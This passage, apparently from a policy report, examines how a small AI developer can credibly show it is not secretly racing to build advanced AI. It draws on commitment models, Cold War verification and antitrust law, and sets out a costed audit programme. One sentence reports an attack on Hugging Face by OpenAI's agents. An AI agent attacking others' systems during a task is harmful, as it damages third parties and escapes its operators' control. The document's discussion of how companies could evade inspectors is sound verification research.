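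North Korea showed how a party can abuse a notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the next day, on the grounds that only one day of notice remained. A developer's promise should therefore state that if the developer cancels a notice, any later notice must run the full 90 days.

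OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI never named an outside judge to decide whether a project qualified. The example company could make a similar promise and name the judge and the test, but this might alarm some of the observers it wants to reassure. The company would in effect be promising to hand research to a larger lab, and that lab's rivals already worry that it might do so secretly.

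### Three models of commitment

Other developers may respond to a credible promise by slowing down. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. Without such commitments, firms may keep racing even when they expect the result to be harmful on balance, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

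One small developer's commitment would probably have little effect on a large lab unless many of its peers made the same one.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, asked when promises need penalties. In their model, two developers each either follow safety precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them works *s* times as fast, but has a probability *r* of losing everything in a disaster. Equally fast developers share the prize, and a faster one takes it all. If the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two conditions describe the problem:

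1. Both developers do better by following the precautions than by both skipping them when (1 − *r*)*s* < 1, which means that *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.
2. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent still does better by skipping them when 3(1 − *r*)*s* > 1, which means that *r* is less than 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 arises because skipping wins a whole prize against a careful opponent and half a prize against another careless one, while being careful wins only half a prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one.

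If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster and the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards a race that leaves them all worse off.

In a model by Han and colleagues, developers can promise to be careful before the race begins. Those that break the promise lose speed as a punishment, while those that never promised go unpunished. Some players promise and then cheat, as a covertly racing company would. Voluntary promises with penalties produced good outcomes for society in every short race the researchers considered. Punishing all risk-taking did not, because it discouraged useful innovation when the danger was low.

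If a company rents its chips, its provider could penalise it by cutting the number it can use, which would slow it down. A cheater that is 50% faster than a careful competitor would have to lose a third of its speed to lose that advantage. If speed were proportional to compute, the provider would have to cut the example company from 2,048 chips to about 1,365. The model's weak point is that its players copy whichever strategy has been successful and do not plan ahead. Stafford and Trager (2022) criticised an earlier model by Han's group for this reason in *The IAEA Solution*.

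Stafford and Trager modelled a bargain inspired by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. In their model, the laggard stops pursuing one dangerous technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Money works less well, because a laggard can take a lump sum and keep racing, and a leader paying in instalments will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal. The bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

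When the rewards for winning are high, a bargain between a leader and a follower works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The example company is probably too far behind to get much from a frontier lab, though it might manage a deal with a slightly larger startup. The bargain also conflicts with the binding devices, because a developer that binds itself permanently can no longer threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing. It could instead make its commitment lapse, after public notice, if that happens.

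### Gorbachev's moratorium and troop cuts

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried both a pause and a cut within four years, with different results. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests while the United States still had new warheads to test. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests, before resuming Soviet testing in February 1987.

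In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists set up seismometers near their main test site. The instruments could help confirm that the tests had stopped, but American officials had more doubts about what the pause meant than about whether it was real. After a round of testing, a hostile government could also have stopped for eighteen months with little loss. It would have kept all its weapons and could have resumed testing whenever it liked, as the Soviets eventually did.

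On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years. It would withdraw and disband six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and also withdraw units trained for assault landings and river crossings. An army needs these forces to invade Western Europe, but they are the ones it can most easily spare if it only means to defend itself. The cuts would therefore have weakened a government planning an attack much more than a peaceful one, and rebuilding the divisions would have taken a long time and been visible to Western satellites.

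The speech persuaded many more people in the West, partly because they already trusted Gorbachev more than in 1985. By the time of the speech, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, and Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan. Some advisers to the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, still suspected a ploy to divide NATO.

If the example company promises to run no large training jobs for six months, its promise resembles the moratorium, and a suspicious rival will ask whether it has just finished one. It would come closer to the troop cuts by ending its lease on three-quarters of its chips and giving up the fast links that let the rest train a large model together. Even if it kept the links, a run of 10^25 operations on the remaining 512 chips would take about 19 months instead of 143 days. Patell and Guest call the extreme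 form of this a foreclosure guarantee, in which the sender makes the feared action impossible for itself. A company that rents its chips cannot fully give such a guarantee, because it can lease chips again much faster than an army can rebuild a tank division. The cut is therefore more convincing if the provider has also agreed not to rent the chips back to the company without 90 days' public notice.

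## Informal relationships and the word of insiders

Contracts and deposits take months to arrange, so when a rumour starts, a research lead at a rival lab is more likely to phone someone they know at the small company and ask whether it is true. A denial is easy to give, and a racing company would want its employee to give one too. It is more credible if the two people deal with each other regularly, because a liar then has something to lose and has to keep the story consistent.

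### When a private assurance carries weight

Suppose, using invented figures, that a friendly lab's shared tests and security warnings are worth $400,000 a year to the example company, which expects them to continue for five years. If the lab has a 50% chance of catching a lie, the company's expected loss from lying is $1 million. That may keep it honest about small matters, such as whether a particular job was really safety work, but it won't keep it honest about a secret project if being trusted is worth $10 million, as in the earlier example. Goodwill also matters less to a company that expects to have the strongest model within six months.

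An employee who lies about the company's work on a phone call may have more to lose than the company does. AI research is a fairly small field, and a research lead whom colleagues catch lying may struggle to recruit people or find another job. A caller should therefore ask a named person to vouch for particular facts, such as the size of last month's largest training run.

Follow-up questions make lying harder. Someone who worked on a real training run can say when it went wrong and who fixed it, and will give much the same answer three weeks later. Suppose an honest research lead has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier answer on any one detail, and a lying one has a 5% chance. Over twenty details, the honest lead has an 82% chance of staying consistent, and the lying one has a 36% chance. If we initially thought there was a 20% chance that the lead was lying, consistent answers would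 lower it to about 10%.

A liar can rehearse, though, and an AI model can now write a detailed and consistent history of a project that never happened. The caller should therefore include some details that a third person can confirm, such as the date of an outage at the cloud provider. Tone of voice is a poor guide to honesty. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed experiments with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

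### What regular contact can look like

| Form | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly call between research leads | Answers that the caller can compare over time | The lead may not know about a secret project |
| Visiting researcher for several months | Daily contact with staff | The host chooses the project and the desk |
| Joint safety project | Shared code and records | The company can keep it apart from its main work |
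| Staff who move between companies | People who understand both places | Their knowledge goes out of date, and confidentiality terms limit what they can say |
| Named contact for worries | A quick answer to a rumour | The contact may turn into a press officer |

The example company could set up the monthly call and the named contact within a week. If two senior people each spent an hour a month on a call with each of three labs, the calls would take 72 staff hours a year. The named contact should have the authority to look at job records and promise an answer within, say, two working days. Hosting a visiting researcher costs more and risks exposing trade secrets, but the visitor would probably notice if half the engineers never discussed their work at lunch.

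People who change jobs can give their new employer a general sense of how their old one operates. They may not reveal its trade secrets, but they can often say whether a rumour about it sounds plausible.

Regular calls that reassure one lab can also alarm other observers. A second lab might suspect the company of secretly passing ideas to the first, since the calls would make that easy. The company can reduce this worry by offering the same calls to several labs and keeping a list of the topics.

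### Friends who do not know

Friendship can make a weak assurance feel strong. A research lead who shared an office with the company's founder for four years may know that the founder is kind and careful about citations, but has learned nothing about the company's chips.

A contact may also be sincere but uninformed. From May 1961, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met dozens of times with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer working in Washington under cover as a journalist. In autumn 1962, Bolshakov passed on an assurance from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. Bolshakov apparently believed this because Moscow had not told him about the nuclear missiles, which an American spy plane photographed on 14 October. Questioning him further would therefore not have caught him in a lie.

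A racing company could use its safety team in the same way. The rival should ask what its contact can know: whether they can see every job on the cluster, whether they attend investor meetings, and whether any colleagues do work they can't ask about. It is more useful for the contact to admit what they don't know than to offer general reassurance.

Even well-founded trust is hard to pass on to others. A research lead may trust a developer's staff after years of conversations with them, but the lead's chief executive hears only "I know these people, and they're fine", and a foreign government hears even less. The developer can help by putting each important assurance in writing and giving a copy to a third party, so that others can later check whether it was true.

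### Pugwash and the seismometers

Scientists on opposite sides of the Cold War built this kind of contact over decades. The Pugwash conferences began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Participants spoke as private individuals, though the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend. Many on both sides advised their governments, so ideas from the meetings could reach officials quickly.

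At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake recorders that could help monitor a ban on underground nuclear tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December and also offered two or three inspections a year, because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told a Soviet diplomat that a handful would be enough. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The two governments never agreed on a number, and their 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The scientists' contacts produced a useful proposal, but an undocumented conversation between diplomats made agreement harder.

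In May 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, and the American physicist Frank von Hippel organised a workshop in Moscow on monitoring nuclear tests. It led to an agreement on 28 May between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Velikhov signed for the Academy and Adrian DeWind for the NRDC, according to Амрамина and Пилипенко's *Советско-американский проект*. Each side would have three seismic stations around its main test site. The aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a moratorium or a ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

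The first station began work near the Soviet site on 9 July, only six weeks after the signing. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* describes how researchers from three American universities set it up. The Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists* reported at the time that the Soviets had never before permitted such measurements on their soil. Two governments that distrusted each other probably would not have moved so fast without the scientists' personal ties.

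The scientists' agreement still needed political approval. The Soviet leadership gave it in *On building seismic stations* (1986), a decision dated the day the first station opened, which instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the leadership supported the agreement. It was acting on a memo signed by the foreign and defence ministers, among others. The US government was sceptical. It had refused to halt its own testing partly on the grounds that nobody could verify a ban, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

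People could assess the evidence from the instruments without liking or trusting Velikhov. A seismologist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science, but still expected valuable measurements. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region to test how sensitive the stations were and how well the rock carried high-frequency waves. Anyone with the training could analyse the recordings. According to Амрамина and Пилипенко, the finding that the Soviets had not exceeded the agreed limit on test size, contrary to American allegations, helped restart stalled talks.

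The Soviet government kept control of access. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the Americans switch off their equipment during its tests. The stations could therefore improve knowledge of the local geology and support the case that monitoring would work, but couldn't directly measure the explosions that most interested American officials. The same two organisations later arranged the warhead measurement aboard the *Slava*.

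A rival's research lead who has a good contact at the example company could use that relationship to ask for a measure that keeps records. For example, the founders might let an engineer from a neutral institute install a program that reads the job scheduler every hour and stores the totals outside the company. They might never agree to this without the friendship, but once the program is running, people who have never met them can use the results.

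### What rivals may lawfully discuss

Competition law limits how far these conversations can go. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they automatically condemn some agreements, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A company that slows down on its own raises little concern, but if it agrees with a competitor that both will slow down, a court may treat the agreement as automatically illegal, and being small is no defence.

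Good motives may not protect a joint pause in court either. Felstead cites a case in which the Supreme Court refused to let an engineering society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The commitments and checks that would make such a pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

A private assurance can easily turn into an offer of this kind. A developer that tells another "We started no training run above 10^24 operations last quarter" is reporting a fact, but if it adds "We won't start one next quarter if you don't," it is proposing a joint limit on output.

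Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint cites the employees' open letter from July but dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's first pacing essay. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A small developer should therefore assume that a lawyer may one day read its private messages too.

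The US government has not set out a clear position on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on it in December 2024 (*State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*, 2026). They had already withdrawn health-care policy statements that protected some information sharing (DLA Piper, 2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) noted in April that the agencies were still focusing on companies that share competitively sensitive information.

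Officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption for AI. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

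In November, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that companies ask for a Justice Department business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion, in which the agency gives its view of a specific plan. A group of small developers could share the cost of a request. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty hurts startups most. The firm has an interest in saying this because it invests in startups, but the same legal bill does take up a larger share of a small company's budget.

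Companies in Europe normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, though the European Commission can issue informal guidance on new legal questions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, slightly overstates this by writing that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver to coordinate.

A neutral intermediary reduces the antitrust risk but does not remove it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect attempts to copy their models. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, they remained unsure how much they could lawfully share. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in their 2025 joint evaluation because they feared regulators. He considers separate contracts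 between each lab and a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement. But if one lab's failed test obliges the others to pause, the contracts still work much like a joint limit on output.

The table is a rough guide for the example company to take to a lawyer.

| Subject | Direct conversation | Through an intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws and safety test methods | Usually low risk | Rarely necessary |
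| Compute used in past quarters | Riskier as it gets more recent and detailed | Better, as a range or a yes-or-no finding |
| Future compute, prices and release dates | Avoid | Still risky if rivals receive them |
| A promise to slow down if a rival does | Avoid | Still risky without legal authority |

The intermediary should collect facts from each company separately and report only whether an agreed statement is true. Each company then decides by itself what to do. An intermediary that passes promises between companies offers little protection, since they can form an illegal agreement through a go-between.

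### What a silent staff proves

A secret project needs people, and any of them might expose it. Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year and decides independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

The chance is about 55% if all 40 employees of the example company know about the project, and about 15% if the company confines it to eight people. The table shows how much a year of silence should lower an observer's suspicion from an initial 20%, assuming nobody falsely reports a benign company.

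| People who know | Chance that each reports in a year | Chance of at least one report | Suspicion after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, at a large lab | 2% | 99.97% | Under 0.1% |
| 40 | 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 8 | 2% | 15% | 18% |
| 8, bound by restrictive agreements | 0.5% | 4% | 19% |
| 8, with strong protection and a reward | 10% | 57% | 10% |

Silence from a small staff is weak evidence that a company isn't racing covertly. It may be weaker still because a racing company would choose its most loyal people and give them large shareholdings. They would also influence one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. The company can't make its staff larger, but it can make each person freer to speak. Raising each person's chance of reporting a covert race from 2% to 10% would make the silence of eight people about as informative as the silence of 40 people at 2%.

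The law does little for employees at a company this small. California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026, but it does not cover the example company's staff because the company is below the law's compute threshold. Developers that are covered cannot stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic dangers, and must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law protects only employees whose contracts fall under California law.

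California also protects employees at companies of any size who report suspected violations of the law. But covert racing is not itself illegal, so an employee who exposes it may have no violation to report unless the company has lied to investors or a government agency. A developer that regularly files signed statements about its compute therefore gives its staff something they can lawfully report if the statements are false. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public safety or national security, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

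Whistleblower protection is of limited use if the recipient of a report can't understand it or won't act on it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The example company could name its outside auditor as a recipient and state in each employment contract that staff and contractors may tell the auditor about undeclared compute, hidden models or secret transfers at any time, including after they leave. A benign company would lose almost nothing by doing this, while a racing company would be giving every insider a safe way to expose it.

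Restrictive exit agreements are a bad sign. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign. His refusal was a costly signal of his sincerity, because he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms.

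Lawyers often copy such terms from one startup to another, so they are not proof of covert racing. If 30% of benign companies and 60% of racing ones used them (invented figures), finding them would raise an observer's estimate that a company is racing from 20% to 33%. An observer can also ask several former employees whether they are free to criticise the company, and it is informative if none of them will answer.

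A reward could encourage insiders to speak. Brundage's proposal for whistleblower bounties draws on the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays tipsters 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A bounty that works well rarely has to be paid, because potential cheats expect somebody to turn them in. The example company could place $1 million with a trustee, who would pay it to the first person to prove the company had an undeclared project. At the returns assumed for the escrow deposit, this would cost a benign company about $60,000 a year.

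Brundage warns that a badly designed bounty could spread sensitive technology, invite disinformation or lead people to create the wrongdoing they then report. False accusations could badly hurt a small company. Suppose the bounty leads to a false report at 5% of benign companies each year, while 57% of racing companies face a true one. A report would then raise the estimated probability that a company is racing from 20% to 74% until somebody investigated it. The trustee should therefore accept evidence only through the auditor, keep the accusation confidential while the auditor checks it, and pay nothing to anyone who helped start the project.

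## Building a programme of signals: a worked case

A small developer can't afford every signal, so it has to choose a few that support different claims. The table ranks the main options for the example company by how much each would burden a racing company relative to its cost to a benign one, highest first. The order is a judgement, and the costs are illustrative.

| Signal | Claims it bears on | Yearly cost if benign | Extra cost if racing | Easiest imitation | Value without a check |
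|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly scoped visits | Use of compute, hidden models | $400,000 | False records, and insiders who all tell the same story | Moving the project to outside staff and chips | The visit is the check |
| Full compute disclosure, with accounts and affiliates' statements | Undeclared compute, use of compute | $110,000 | Somebody else has to pay for the secret chips | An investor rents a second cluster | Cheap talk |
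| Shared resident evaluator, one day a week | Use of compute, hidden models, warning of a change | $110,000 | The secret has to stay out of the office | Separate staff elsewhere | The evaluator is the check |
| 90 days' notice, written into a contract | Warning of a change | $36,000 and a cash reserve | Loss of surprise, or a penalty | Racing through an affiliate that the contract omits | Cheap talk |
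| Reward and legal waiver for insiders | Undeclared compute, hidden models, transfers | $60,000 | Every insider has a reason to talk | Telling only a few loyal people | Cheap talk |
| Capability ceiling | Hidden models, warning of a change | $20,000 | It has to hide its best model from the evaluator | Leaving that model off the list | Cheap talk |
| Refusing money that comes with a deadline | Intentions only | Growth | The cluster its plan needs | A friendly fund stages the offer | Cheap talk |
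| Publishing capabilities methods | Transfers of those methods | A commercial advantage | Its lead | Publishing a year late | Some, since anyone can try the method |
| Provider's statement alone | Size of the declared cluster | $4,000 | None, if the project is elsewhere | A second cluster | Weak |
| Safety papers | Use of compute, slightly | Staff time | None | Assigning five people to write them | Very weak |
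| Private assurance | Whatever the contact knows | A few hours | One person's reputation | A contact who knows nothing | Nearly cheap talk |
| Public denial or statement of principles | None | None | None | Copying the wording | Cheap talk |

Most of the entries marked as cheap talk become informative once an auditor can check them or somebody can enforce them, except the last one, which contains nothing specific to check.

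None of the higher-ranked signals does much to rule out secret transfers. The reward for insiders is probably the best of them, but it won't help if the transfer consists of one founder telling one outsider.

### One year of work

The example company decides in January to build a programme from a few of these signals. Staff time costs $1,200 a day, as in the earlier examples.

| When | Step | Staff-days | Outside costs | Total |
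|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Write the claim | 10 | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| January | Start the logs | 30 | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Early April | Get the provider's and accountants' confirmations | 10 | $40,000 | $52,000 |
| Late April | Admit a scoped visit | 30 | $148,000 | $184,000 |
| May | Publish the findings | 5 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| June | Sign a binding promise of notice | 5 | $30,000 | $36,000 |
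| July and October | Repeat the checks | 40 | $100,000 | $148,000 |
| | **Whole year** | **130** | **$356,000** | **$512,000** |

This is about 1% of what the company spends on chips and salaries. The figures assume a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which is now on the low side. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an October transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74, the company's yearly chip bill would be $49 million instead of $36 million, but the programme would cost only about $33,000 more.

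**Write the claim.** The founders begin with a statement that somebody could prove false:

> From 1 January to 31 March, the company and its affiliates used no AI compute except 2,048 H100 chips from one provider and the AI services listed below. Between 45% and 55% of the chip-hours went to capabilities R&D, and no training run exceeded 10^24 operations. No model inside the company scored more than three points above the best open-weight model. Nobody gave an unpublished training method to another developer or a government. The company will give 90 days' public notice before it rents more chips or starts a larger run.

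The claim comes first because it determines what the logs have to record. While writing it, the founders may realise they don't know whether it is true and may have to ask, for example, whether anybody has been using a friend's cluster. The lawyer who reviews the claim can also add the clause that lets staff report undeclared work to the auditor.

**The company starts its logs before announcing anything.** Each day it sends fingerprints of its job records to an outside party, and it tells nobody else yet. If it announced the programme first, it would have nothing to show a rival who asked about the previous month. Logs that began before anyone accused the company are also more convincing than logs that began a week after.

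The company gets two outside confirmations when the first quarter ends. The provider sends its statement of chips and hours directly to the inspectors, and an accountant lists everything the company paid for. The inspectors need both before they arrive so that they can compare the logs with records the company didn't write.

**Admitting the visit.** The visit costs about $100,000, and rerunning 1% of the quarter's computing adds $88,000. Both figures could easily be too low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) loosely estimates that even its most basic audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more. Neither would detect an undisclosed training run, so a company accused of covert racing should pay for a narrow inspection of its compute and models, not a general safety audit.

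Inspectors may also need a large budget for AI. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in AI credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The example company should pay in advance for any AI credits its inspectors need and let them choose another vendor's model. The company has no official list of inspectors to draw on. SB 813, a bill that California's legislature passed in August, gives the state until January 2028 to certify independent verifiers.

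**Publishing the findings.** The company makes its public declaration after the visit because inspectors often find honest mistakes that it should correct first. Before the visit, it has to promise that the inspectors may publish whatever they find. Otherwise, a racing company could arrange several visits and publish only the findings from the one that went well.

Dean and Larsen also recommend publishing where false reports are punished, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. The example company has neither, because it is below the law's thresholds and its shares are not publicly traded. It could include the same statement in its quarterly letter to investors, whom it can't lawfully deceive while selling them shares. Dean and Larsen expect liability for false reports to also make executives check their own company more carefully, since employees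 may be hiding something from them.

**The company then adds the promise of notice.** This step comes late because inspectors can't recognise a change of course until they have established what the company is doing now. It also restricts the founders most. Brundage acknowledges that signalling decisively that they are benign may require some organisations to give up more flexibility than they can accept. If the company would not otherwise hold the $12 million reserve that the promise needs, it also loses $720,000 a year, at the returns assumed for the escrow deposit. That is more than the rest of the programme costs.

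The inspectors would repeat the audit each quarter. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. In their April report, the inspectors might state that the findings expire on 31 July, or earlier if the company rents more chips, changes owners or replaces the person who runs the cluster. Later rounds are cheaper because the inspectors already know the records.

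The company can ask a rival lab for something in return for these reports, such as one of its safety tests, but it can't ask for a promise to slow down because that would create an antitrust risk.

### If the company can afford only one or two steps

A company that can afford only one step should start the logs. A basic version costs about $16,000 in total, which covers about eight staff-days and $6,000 a year to store fewer saved models. The logs will persuade hardly anyone at first, but the company can't go back later to record the years it missed.

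The second step should be a short visit. Two inspectors for three days, plus twelve staff-days to help them, would cost about $32,000. The inspectors can ask the provider for its statement directly. Together, the two steps would cost less than $50,000. They would support the claim about the use of declared compute fairly well, but the claim about undeclared compute only slightly. If even this is too expensive, the company can keep the logs and tell observers that it will accept a visit whenever one of them pays for it.

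### Adding up the evidence

By May, an observer has seen the provider's statement, the company's logs and the inspectors' report. Suppose the observer began with a 20% suspicion that the company was racing covertly, or odds of 4 to 1 that it was not, and gives the three pieces of evidence likelihood ratios of 1.5, 3 and 4 in the company's favour. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 18, so the odds rise to 72 to 1 and the suspicion falls to about 1.4%.

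But the inspectors may have relied on the same logs. If so, the observer has to ask how much the visit adds when a company's logs already look clean. Suppose that 80% of benign companies with clean logs would pass the visit. Only 20% of all racing companies would pass, which gives the ratio of 4. But racing companies that have produced clean-looking logs are more likely to deceive inspectors who rely on those logs, and perhaps 60% of them would pass. The visit's ratio is then 80/60, or about 1.3.

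| What the inspectors did | Ratio for the visit | Combined ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered their own evidence | 4 | 18 | 1.4% |
| Worked mainly from the company's logs | 1.3 | 6 | 4% |
| Repeated the company's summary | 1 | 4.5 | 5% |

Treating related evidence as independent is probably the most common mistake in judging a programme like this one. A small company may have a single job database, and its compute disclosure, the inspectors' totals, the figures in its papers and the research lead's answers on the phone may all come from it. An observer then seems to have four sources that agree, but one false database would explain all of them.

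Signals can also fail together because they share a blind spot. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that look like the example company, 80 are not racing, 15 have a secret project on their declared cluster, and 5 have one on chips that an investor pays for. The logs, the provider's statement and the visit expose 14 of the 15 but none of the 5. Of the 86 companies that still appear not to be racing, six are, or 7%. Further checks on the declared cluster can't bring this below about 6%, even if they catch the last project there. If the investors' records exposed three of the five, the figure would fall to less than 4%.

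Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification to be largely independent for this reason. At the highest level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want several audit teams with no shared dependencies. The example company can't pay for that, but it can get some of the benefit if the inspectors interview staff before reading any logs, get invoices directly from the provider and let the accountant reach a separate conclusion.

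Signals can also contradict each other, as CSET warns. Suppose that in May a recruiter for the example company advertises for somebody with "experience of the largest training runs". If 15% of racing companies and 5% of benign ones would place such an advertisement, seeing it cuts the combined ratio from 6 to 2 and raises the suspicion from 4% to 11%. Rosenstock notes that companies can't choose which of their actions observers will read as signals. One person at the company should therefore check its job advertisements, investor presentations and press releases against the claim.

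### A gap in the logs

In July, the provider's invoices show 4.47 million chip-hours for the second quarter, but the company's logs record only 4.35 million. The missing 120,000 chip-hours could have supplied about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, far too few to train a frontier model but enough for many useful experiments.

The gap alone is weak evidence of racing. If 30% of benign companies and 40% of racing ones would have a gap like this in any quarter, it raises a 4% suspicion of racing only to 5%. The company's reaction is more informative. An honest company usually doesn't know the cause yet, so it reports the gap at once, stops deleting records and gives inspectors the provider's raw data for the missing hours. Here the engineers eventually find that a software update stopped the logging on 128 chips for 39 days. The company publishes the correction and states how many hours it still can't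 explain.

A racing company has to keep anyone from looking closely at those hours, so it is more likely to offer a confident explanation before investigating, hand over a summary instead of the raw data, or report that the relevant records no longer exist. If 80% of benign companies and 25% of racing ones would open everything within a week, doing so lowers the suspicion to 1.7%, which is less than before the gap appeared, while failing to do so raises it to 17%.

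For cases where the first answer doesn't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses. They wrote the list for agreements between states, but the example company could adapt it:

1. The inspectors ask for clarification, and the company answers within two working days.
2. They investigate the missing hours more closely, with more interviews and a larger sample of the jobs that ran around the same time.
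3. They see material that the rules normally protect, such as the code itself.
4. The company switches off some or all of its chips while they work. Switching off the whole cluster would waste about $98,000 a day in rent.
5. The company forfeits part of its deposit even if the evidence stays ambiguous, so that it can't hide a large violation in a series of small gaps.

North Korea's first nuclear declaration is an example of a party blocking this process. North Korea submitted the declaration in May 1992, and inspections began soon afterwards. According to the IAEA, the plutonium and waste North Korea had declared did not match the agency's analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two undeclared structures of a kind usually used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had planted trees to disguise them, according to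 a United Nations account.

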